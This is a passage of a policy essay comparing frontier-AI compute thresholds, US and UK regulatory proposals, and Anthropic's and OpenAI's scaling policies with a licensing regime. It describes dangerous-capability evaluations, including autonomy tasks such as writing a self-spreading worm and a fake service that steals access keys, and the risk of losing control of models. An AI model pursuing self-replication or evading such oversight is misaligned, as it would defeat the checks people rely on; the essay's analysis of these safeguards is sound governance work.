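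The duty to test was also weak. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted, on subjects such as biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication, so a company that tested less had less to report. Heim and Koessler at one point summarise the order as requiring companies to carry out red-teaming and secure the weights, but the text requires only reports on both.

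### The cluster figure

The thresholds for models and for clusters fit together. A cluster that runs at exactly 10²⁰ operations a second reaches 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. That assumes full theoretical speed, which training runs do not achieve. At 40% of it, for example, the same run would take about 29 days. By Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100, a cluster of this capacity would need about 320,000 of those chips.

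The duty to report clusters therefore gave the government early notice of places where someone could train a reportable model in weeks, but not of every place where someone could train one. A cluster a tenth of the size was exempt, yet at full speed it could finish the same run in about 116 days. The developer would still have had to report the model, but the government would not have had a cluster report as an independent sign that such a model might be trained there.

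### GPT-4 on both sides of the line

The senators' framework, published within two months of the order, uses GPT-4 as its example of a model whose developer would have to register with an oversight body. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the order's threshold. By that estimate, OpenAI would not have had to report the model under the order's threshold.

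Blumenthal and Hawley wanted authority over products that people were already using, whereas the order's threshold of 10²⁶ exempted GPT-4 and anything smaller and applied to later models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the frontier would move from GPT-4's level to 10²⁶ in about 14 months. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of the order's, and Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-4 well above it.

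There was little science behind any of these numbers. Heim and Koessler concede that the risk from models trained on different amounts of computation is highly uncertain, so a threshold may be low enough to include harmless models or high enough to miss dangerous ones. Later proposals for international agreements still use very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several, including one that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and two that would set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

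### Better methods and a fixed number

A threshold written into law stays fixed while training methods improve. Larsen estimated in 2023 that the computation needed to build a dangerous model fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If so, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 4 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth of the original amount, by October 2026. A developer could then build an equally capable model without having to report it.

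Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made this central to her case against such rules. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They thought regulators should use the number of operations to choose which models to examine, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards the developer needs.

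Their reply works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. If developers only have to file a report, covering a harmless model creates some extra paperwork, whereas requiring a licence for it could delay a product by months. The reply is much weaker for models that a threshold misses, because a regulator can't follow up on a model it doesn't know about. Hooker's objection therefore applies most strongly to small, efficient models, while a register is easiest to justify for the newest and largest ones.

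Lowering the computing threshold every year is the obvious remedy, but there are also good reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler note that experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Cheaper chips also bring more small companies above it. Larsen preferred to let an agency adjust several criteria, including computing power, the cost of the training run and the model's predicted capabilities.

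Another remedy is to count effective compute, as Anthropic did when it set the intervals between its tests. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) recommended that licensing thresholds also adapt to better methods. This would deal with the drift, but someone would have to measure how much better each new method was, and the people best able to do that work for the developer. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. A regulator that used it would lose much of the advantage of raw computation, which outsiders can check.

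### Ability gained after the main training run

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more selective set of data, usually takes about 1% of the main run's computation. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training computation. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, under the order's threshold, could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ or more.

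Adding the extra operations to the total would not solve this, because 1% more computation barely changes the total even when it greatly improves the model. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count for that reason, and because other companies often do it repeatedly after release. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked, so leaving out everything after the main run is now harder to defend.

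A larger gap is that training thresholds don't count the computation spent when people use the model. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best one, and neither adds to its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. A hundredfold difference would put the second model far below every threshold now in American law. The user has to pay for the extra computation with every answer, which limits how widely the ability spreads but would not deter a well-funded attacker who needs only one good answer.

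*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the computation used to train a model with the computation used to run it, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. This would describe a model's abilities better than training computation alone, but it would be awkward as a legal trigger because the developer can't know before training how much computation customers will use to run the model, and the same model would have a different score for each customer.

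The paper also discusses training spread over several sites, which reinforcement learning makes easier because the machines need to exchange updates less often. Biden's order required developers to report a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, so a developer using five smaller data centres might have had no cluster to report. The threshold for reporting models would still have applied, because it counted operations wherever they took place.

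### Thresholds in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In his own AI order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The figure of 10²⁶ survives in two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, appears to use it too, although the July text prints the number as "10✖26".

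| Rule | Training threshold | Main duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework | Takes effect in January 2027 |
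| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit | Bill |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among the states on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The threshold in these laws determines which developers must do so. Writing and publishing safety rules is much closer to adopting a scaling policy than to applying for a licence.

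In October 2023 the threshold was higher than the training computation of every publicly known model, and so applied only to the next generation of models. If training computation had continued to grow fourfold each year from GPT-4's level, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations, over twenty times the threshold. The threshold would then also cover many models well behind the leading ones.

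Obernolte's bill addresses this partly by adding financial criteria. Its main publishing duties apply to a developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The bill also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold. A Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. The bill requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are the main reason for wanting a lower threshold. The official could therefore find that dangerous models fall below the threshold but be unable to lower it.

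The bill's licensing provisions apply to inspectors rather than developers. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the very largest developers, and could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

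## UK proposals: Labour's licences and the government's voluntary route

In October 2023, President Biden used an existing law to impose a reporting duty on AI developers. The British government chose not to impose any new legal duties on them that year. Labour, then in opposition, called for licences in June, but by early November it was promising a measure much closer to Biden's order.

### A white paper without new duties

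A white paper is a document in which British ministers explain a policy, often before they legislate. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), presented to Parliament on 29 March, left AI to the regulators Britain already had, such as those for finance, competition and data protection. IOSH's *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation*, a notice from a professional body for workplace safety, lists the five principles that regulators would apply:

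- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right.

Ministers planned no AI law or AI regulator, as Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* reported. The law firm Wiggin noted one possible exception: when Parliament had time, regulators might be given a statutory duty to consider the principles. That duty would not have applied to developers.

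The approach resembles IBM's "precision regulation" and has the same weakness. If a bank used a chatbot to decide on loans, the financial regulator could ask whether it treated customers fairly. But no regulator had the job of asking the chatbot's developer, before release, whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

### Powell's licence

In June, Lucy Powell told techUK, the technology industry's trade body, that the white paper was already out of date. LabourList's *Labour smartly focuses on real AI threats not just sci-fi hypotheticals* (2023) agreed and praised her focus on present harms. In an interview with the Guardian that week, which Fox News quoted at length, Powell complained that no rules governed how companies built, managed or controlled large language models. She wanted a system "where you have to have a license in order to build these models". She warned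 of bias, discrimination and surveillance, along with economic disruption on the scale of the factory closures of the 1970s and 1980s.

Powell left nearly all of the licensing scheme's design open. The reports of her interviews mention no compute or capability threshold, no test for models to pass, no grounds for refusing a licence and no penalty for building without one. According to The Spectator, when a BBC radio presenter asked how the framework would work, she replied "I don't have all the answers" and said she would quickly put together a group to work on it with the government.

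Powell's two examples, medicines and nuclear power, would also lead to different licences. A drug company can develop a medicine before it has a licence to sell it, although it needs approval for trials on people. The regulator then judges the evidence for that product. A nuclear operator needs a licence for its site before it builds the reactor. Powell's phrase "in order to build" fits the nuclear example.

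The difference matters in Britain because most frontier developers are American. A British licence to build could apply to a model that Google DeepMind trained in London, but not to one that OpenAI trained in the United States. A licence to sell could cover both, just as an American drug company needs British approval to sell medicines in Britain. But this licence would come too late if somebody stole a dangerous model before its launch, or if the developer lost control of it during internal use. Powell would probably have needed both kinds of licence.

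The Labour leader, Keir Starmer, was more cautious the following week. New Statesman (2023) quotes him telling London Tech Week that there would have to be "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort" and that regulation was needed for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The magazine added that this could include a licensing regime, but it does not quote Starmer mentioning one.

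### Sunak's case for not rushing

The Conservative government also seemed to be moving towards more regulation in June. In *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), the law firm Stephenson Harwood described a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as a further step away from an innovation-first approach. However, Sunak wanted to develop any rules with the leading companies.

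Sunak chose "not to rush to regulate" AI in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He did warn that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He also said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, which were under pressure to build the best models fastest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The government would instead learn to test models itself through a new AI Safety Institute, which would build on a taskforce with £100 million of funding.

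He gave two reasons for holding back from legislation. He had a general presumption in favour of innovation, and he argued that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. The second reason is a reasonable objection to a licence with a fixed pass mark, since the senators' framework had shown how hard it was to decide what tests a model should have to pass. It is a much weaker objection to compulsory reporting or testing, because either would help the government understand the technology.

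Sunak's premise that developers can't be trusted to mark their own homework also supports compulsion, because an outside examiner should not have to depend on their permission to examine the models. Yet he said that the companies had "trusted" Britain with privileged access, which they gave voluntarily and could withdraw.

### What the government asked companies to publish

In September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists seven companies that received the request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but Inflection published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic had already answered the request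 in a letter of 5 October, as it explains in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*.

On the same day the government published a guide to what such policies might contain. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine processes. Six of them, such as red-teaming and protecting a model's weights, correspond to promises that companies had made at the White House in July. The government added the monitoring of misuse and the control of training data, and put "responsible capability scaling" first. This was its name for the approach that Anthropic and ARC Evals called responsible scaling. It has seven practices:

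1. Assess the risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring them afterwards.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit in advance to particular safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage, from further training to public release.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are missing.
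6. Share details of the assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make people inside the company accountable, and let outsiders verify that it follows the policy.

Under the guidance, a company should define each threshold by observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It should also set a lower "buffer" threshold, so that safeguards are in place before the model reaches the unacceptable level. Suppose a company decides never to release a model that greatly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It might choose a set of hacking tasks, treat success on half of them as the unacceptable level, and act when a model completes a quarter. When a model reached a threshold, the company would inform the government and propose safeguards. It would report again before deployment, after assessing the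 remaining risk.

In a later chapter, on reporting, the government came close to describing a licence application. Before training, a company would tell officials the most computation it planned to use, where the computers were and who provided them. It would also submit a safety assessment "justifying why and how the training run is sufficiently low-risk to execute". This went further than Biden's order, which required American companies to describe their planned training but not to justify it. But submitting the British assessment would have been voluntary, and officials would not have approved or rejected it, so a company could have started training soon after sending it.

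The government said that readers should not take the guide "as government policy that must be enacted" and that ministers were not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of measures. It described the guide as "for information only" and said companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. A company could therefore ignore the entire guide without breaking the law or, unless it had made a separate commitment, a promise.

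### How the six companies scored

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published a quick comparison of the companies' policies with the guide. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues divided the guide into 42 practices. Fifteen people, including specialists in AI safety, regulation and forecasting, gave each company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it possibly met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The maximum was 84 points, and grades ran from A (90% or more) to F (less than 50%).

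| Company | Score | Grade | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Little on checking training data, apparently because it thought the question concerned users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Still preparing its approach to capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not published that policy |
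| Amazon | 58% | E | A short reply, with no commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Weak on protecting model weights and monitoring misuse |

The government's announcement had said that "several" companies were already putting capability scaling into action. That may have been true of their internal work, but only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. None of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. Meta's mark was low partly because it releases model weights.

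The scores are useful for finding gaps but much less useful for ranking companies by safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assessed what companies had written, so a company could earn full marks for a practice it described well and later neglected. Every practice also carried the same weight. If the seven parts of capability scaling counted as seven of the 42 practices, as they probably did, they were worth 14 of the 84 points. A company with no scaling policy could then have scored 83%, one percentage point more than Anthropic, by earning full marks on everything else. A summary posted beneath *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* ranks the companies differently. It places OpenAI's policy level with Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's well below both, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI were only one percentage point apart in the Leverhulme assessment.

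Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that regulation was needed to ensure that companies followed best practice. The government had produced a standard detailed enough for outsiders to assess companies against, but it had not given anyone the power to act when a company scored poorly.

### The smoke alarm

At the Bletchley Park summit, Donelan treated voluntary scaling policies and regulation as separate topics that would complement each other. In her speech of 1 November, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she asked developers to discuss capability scaling and policymakers to discuss "pathways to regulation".

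Her statement to the House of Commons eight days later was less balanced. She described responsible capability scaling as "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers" (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023, Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record). The comparison is partly apt, because an alarm gives a warning and leaves people to act on it. But English law requires landlords to fit smoke alarms, while no law required AI developers to have a scaling policy.

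Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, pointed out that every commitment from the summit was voluntary. He asked how the government would compel a new company with an advanced model to join, and what would happen if an existing participant stopped co-operating. He also noted that the King's Speech, which lists the bills a government plans for the coming session of Parliament, included a bill on pedicabs in London but none on frontier AI.

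Donelan did not answer the questions about newcomers and defectors. She replied that a law would take about a year, that the next models would arrive within six months, and that the companies' agreement to let governments test models before release was "monumental". When Greg Clark, a Conservative who chaired the Commons science committee, urged her to reconsider, she conceded that "we will eventually have to legislate" but said she wanted to understand the risks first. She later told a Commons committee that there would be no AI bill in that parliamentary session.

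Her timetable was a good reason to seek voluntary testing at once, but not to delay the bill. By her own estimate, a bill started that November would have been law by late 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, had argued after the summit that "any effective governance must be backed by legislation", PoliticsHome reported.

### A substitute, at least for a time

In late 2023, ministers used voluntary arrangements in place of law. When MPs asked for legislation, Donelan cited the testing agreement as a reason to wait. She did not claim that the agreement made legislation permanently unnecessary, so it was a temporary substitute, but the government set no date for replacing it.

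The companies' scaling policies were a smaller part of the government's voluntary route than the testing agreement and the new institute. The government had ruled out new legislation in March, before Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September, so at most the policies made an existing preference easier to defend.

The government formalised its position in February 2024 in its reply to feedback on the white paper. The reply, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has a section on "the case for new responsibilities" for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Ministers said they would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, but would legislate only if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. This gave companies a reason to keep their promises, but it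 also made voluntary action an explicit ground for not legislating.

The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2024), took the reply to mean that there would be no new AI legislation. In its foreword (copy hosted by the law firm Sidley), the UK government claimed that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "all supported the UK's approach". OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the US Congress for licensing a few months earlier. Supporting the British approach did not necessarily mean opposing a later law, but the foreword shows how readily ministers could use the companies' approval to defend a policy without legislation.

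### From a licence to a statutory code

Labour's plans had changed by then. After Sunak's October speech, the shadow technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called him an "inaction man", as The Independent reported, and promised binding rules. LBC reported that companies would have to tell the government before training a model above a certain capability threshold, and conduct safety tests under independent oversight. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* reports that they would also need strong information security.

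Labour's plan was registration with mandatory testing. None of the three reports mentions a licence or a power to refuse permission, so Labour had moved to a less strict proposal than Powell's without announcing the change. The plan also had a technical problem, because a company would have had to forecast a model's capabilities to know whether it had to report the training run.

In February 2024 Kyle proposed to turn the Bletchley agreement into law. He told the BBC, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," and companies would have to release all their test data, according to National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government*. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* links the plan to Labour's view that politicians had acted too slowly on social media. The voluntary agreement complemented the push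 for legislation by giving the opposition something specific to make compulsory. Later that month, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), Kyle told Donelan that her government's own paper accepted that every country would need mandatory reporting for frontier AI, and asked why she was waiting for a Labour government to introduce it.

Kyle repeated the promise of legislation in June 2024, a few weeks before the general election, as Krupa (2024) reported in *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says*. In its manifesto, Labour narrowed the promise to binding regulation for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

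### Labour in office

Labour won the election in July 2024. In the King's Speech that month, covered by Deniston, Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the government committed to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it set no deadline and announced no AI bill.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had voluntarily agreed to identify, assess and manage AI risks (Opinio Juris, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, 2025). By the time Labour took office, companies had therefore made more commitments than Kyle had proposed to make compulsory, and the government still had no statute to enforce them.

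People close to the party kept up the pressure. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that leading companies were racing to build autonomous systems that could outcompete people at most valuable work. The article also suggested a reason for the delay. The government expected AI to bring growth, cheaper energy and medical advances, and was investing heavily in the infrastructure, so ministers might have avoided a frontier AI bill even if no company had published a scaling policy.

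Oli Ritchie used the same priorities to argue for a law. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a newsletter article addressed to the Labour politician Andy Burnham, he wrote that a country planning to build its public services on a few American and Chinese models needs those models to meet minimum standards of reliability, transparency and safety. He compared going without such standards to the light regulation of banks before 2008, which had looked good for growth until the crisis. His argument fits a licence to sell better than Powell's licence to build, because Britain's power over foreign developers comes mainly from being their customer.

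The government's AI update of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, which would reverse the white paper's decision to leave AI to existing regulators.

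## The scaling policies compared with the conditions of a licence

At the end of 2023, neither Britain nor the United States had a licensing law, so the most detailed rules for frontier models were the ones companies had written for themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies covered much of what a licensing authority would have had to decide, such as which abilities are dangerous, when to test for them and what should happen after a bad result.

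### ARC Evals' five components

ARC Evals, now METR, thought a good scaling policy needed five components. A model that might help somebody make a bioweapon can illustrate them.

- Limits: the developer states which test results would make it unsafe to continue, such as evidence that the model can guide a novice through the laboratory work.
- Protections: it lists the safeguards that such a model would need. Here they are security that keeps thieves from the weights, and restrictions that keep users from getting the dangerous help.
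- Evaluation: it sets out the tests that should catch early signs of the ability, and when it will run them.
- Response: if the model passes the limit before the protections are ready, the developer pauses.
- Accountability: outsiders can check that the developer is keeping to the policy, and the developer can't change it in a hurry or in secret.

The right response depends on which protection is missing. A developer that can't stop users from getting help with a bioweapon should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't keep the weights safe, the problem is worse because merely possessing the model is dangerous. It should protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing more models with that ability. For abilities that could lead to human extinction, ARC Evals thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause, since adequate safeguards could require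 major scientific advances.

ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, because whether anyone had to stop would depend on test results. It also suggested an exception, because a reckless developer may overtake a cautious one that pauses. A policy could allow a developer to continue when other companies' scaling has become unacceptably dangerous and the developer has tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

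The company is open about the exception, but needs it only because a scaling policy binds only the company that adopts it. A licensing law would also bind the competitor, at least within one country.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of its policy on this model. The policy covers only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A catastrophe here means an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy does not cover bias or privacy, which the senators and Powell also wanted to address.

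Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely following the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic put its Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful enough to cause a catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

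A model also counts as ASL-3 if someone could bring it to that level with extra training and tools costing less than 1% of the cost of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $1 million. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to lower its level, because a thief could probably remove the refusals for less than that.

Each level has containment measures for possessing a model and deployment measures for using it. Under ASL-3 containment, criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and even a state could not do so without significant expense. For deployment, world-class experts must try and fail to get seriously useful help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. If a company planned to release the weights, the experts would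 also have to try altering the model, and Anthropic conceded that such a release might be unable to pass. The senators' framework has no equivalent test for open models.

### The timetable and the safety buffer

Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

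A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, with a buffer that it aimed to set at sixfold. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. The tests should then trigger at D/6. In the worst case, the company tests just below D/6 and finds nothing. The next test comes at four times that amount:

4 × D/6 = 2D/3

This test triggers while the model is still below D, and training would have to grow by another 50% to reach D. The company can use that margin to run the tests while training continues. A threefold buffer would be too small, because the next test would come at 4D/3, after the model had become dangerous.

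The weakness is that nobody knows D. A test shows which tasks a model can do today, so any claim about a model with six times as much computation is a forecast. Anthropic acknowledged that its first set of tests would not be comprehensive.

### The 50% threshold

The threshold for autonomy is the most precise part of the policy. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One is to write a simple worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that runs on a language model, and another is to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service that steals customers' access keys.

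The model gets ten tries at each task, with up to about $1,000 of computation per try, and passes the task if any try succeeds. It reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of the five tasks, which means three.

This threshold is easy to trigger. If a model succeeds in only one try in ten on average, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a task is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Anthropic chose this rule because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds far more often.

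Anthropic's policy set no comparable number for misuse. The company was still working with biosecurity experts to decide what a "substantial" increase in risk would be, and had not published its tests. Although the policy was precise about a model that might act on its own, it therefore left most of the judgement about bioweapons to the company.

### What happens when a test triggers

If Anthropic already has the containment measures for the next level, it activates them and continues training. Otherwise it pauses and investigates, and the next step depends on what it finds:

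- The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level. Anthropic writes new tests, updates the policy with its board's approval and resumes training.
- The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the level after that and put the containment measures in place.
- The model has already passed into the next level. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

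If Anthropic discovers that a model it already sells is more capable than the tests showed, it stops offering the model to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks.

Writing new tests after a bad result is the easiest way out of a pause. METR (2024) later accepted that pausing to develop better tests would often be the right response, but warned that developers might be under intense pressure to write tests that produce the result they want. A licensing law could require an official to agree that the old test was wrong. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required agreement from the company's board, which also had reasons to want the run to continue.

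Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters because a company that would go bankrupt if it stopped for six months can't credibly promise to stop.

### Whether the promise to pause meant much

Commenters beneath *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy could force it to pause. One critic could not imagine the policy stopping Anthropic when it wanted to continue, since it could complete its list of security measures and carry on. The critic added that Anthropic could satisfy its promise to define ASL-4 with a short post containing almost anything. A defender of the policy replied that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way, because a company that can avoid stopping by preparing in time has a strong reason to prepare. A prediction market cited in the exchange put the chance of Anthropic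 pausing for at least a month at 35%.

The defender was right that protecting weights from everyone but well-funded states is expensive, and that a deadline holding up the next model is a good incentive to pay for it. The critic was right about ASL-4, and the defender accepted that this part was a promise to be fulfilled later.

The critic and the defender disagreed more deeply about the burden of proof. Under version 1.0, Anthropic continues until a test shows danger, whereas the critic wanted a developer to show that a model was safe before continuing. The defender had some sympathy with this but worried that evidence of safety might come only from building the model. Drug and nuclear licences put the burden on the applicant, but the senators' four programmes would have put little of it on the developer.

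### Who could change Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it. The company expected most changes to be small, but the policy did not prohibit large ones.

The emergency clause covers a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, that is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent. If AI would help defend against the threat, Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

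Anthropic's emergency clause is narrower than the exception ARC Evals suggested, because an ordinary careless competitor would not trigger it. It is also less demanding, because Anthropic would not have to declare its own scaling unsafe. Governments would have a right to be consulted but no veto. In practice, the ordinary procedure for changes mattered more than the emergency clause, because the board could use it to loosen the rules without an emergency.

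Anthropic named a responsible scaling officer to report to the board and the trust every quarter, including on any failures. It also promised an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches by the time it reached ASL-3. Both checks are sensible but internal. Outside audits of the safety measures appear only in the early ideas for ASL-4.

### OpenAI's two documents

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a team that would study catastrophic risks and write a Risk-Informed Development Policy. The announcement listed four areas of risk but set no thresholds and made no promise to pause. OpenAI later renamed the policy the Preparedness Framework. In its statement for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because a model can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale. The difference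 was only in wording, since Anthropic and ARC Evals both used "scaling" to include better methods.

The summit statement also described a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Neither company could release a model above a certain capability threshold without the board's approval, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. Of the arrangements the two developers described, this came closest to requiring outside approval. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold its models, and the board did not decide whether to train a model.

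On 6 December, Mądry told a Senate forum that OpenAI's framework would include thresholds that trigger changes to security, development and deployment (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. In September, ARC Evals had hoped that more than one developer would have a policy within a few months, and this happened.

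OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. In biology, for example, a model was rated high if it enabled someone who had taken a basic undergraduate course to create a known type of threat, and critical if it enabled anyone to do so.

Each model gets one rating before safeguards and another after. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A model rated high before safeguards would also need stronger security. OpenAI could therefore continue training a model that gave undergraduates real help with a bioweapon, and could release it once safeguards lowered the risk to medium. Restricting the model to trusted customers might be enough to lower the risk that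 far.

OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, after every doubling of effective compute as well as before and after training. However, its sample test results had the letters X and Y in place of percentages. In the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, one commentator liked the structure but feared that the thresholds were far too high. The commentator wrote that a system might kill everyone without being rated critical in any category. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* recommended that OpenAI explain how it would apply safeguards at the high and critical levels, and publish test results where possible.

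OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic about who decides. The company's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of employees, which makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he names, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can also act without the advisory group.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership could still approve or reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, recommends that OpenAI end this power and make the thresholds externally enforceable.

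### The policies beside a licence

The table compares both policies with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the most developed of the American licensing outlines to come from legislators that year.

| | Anthropic, version 1.0 | OpenAI, beta framework | Blumenthal–Hawley licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major new method | Developing a "sophisticated" general-purpose model or one for high-risk uses |
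| Activities covered | Training, storing weights, internal use and release | Training, security and release | Development, with testing before release |
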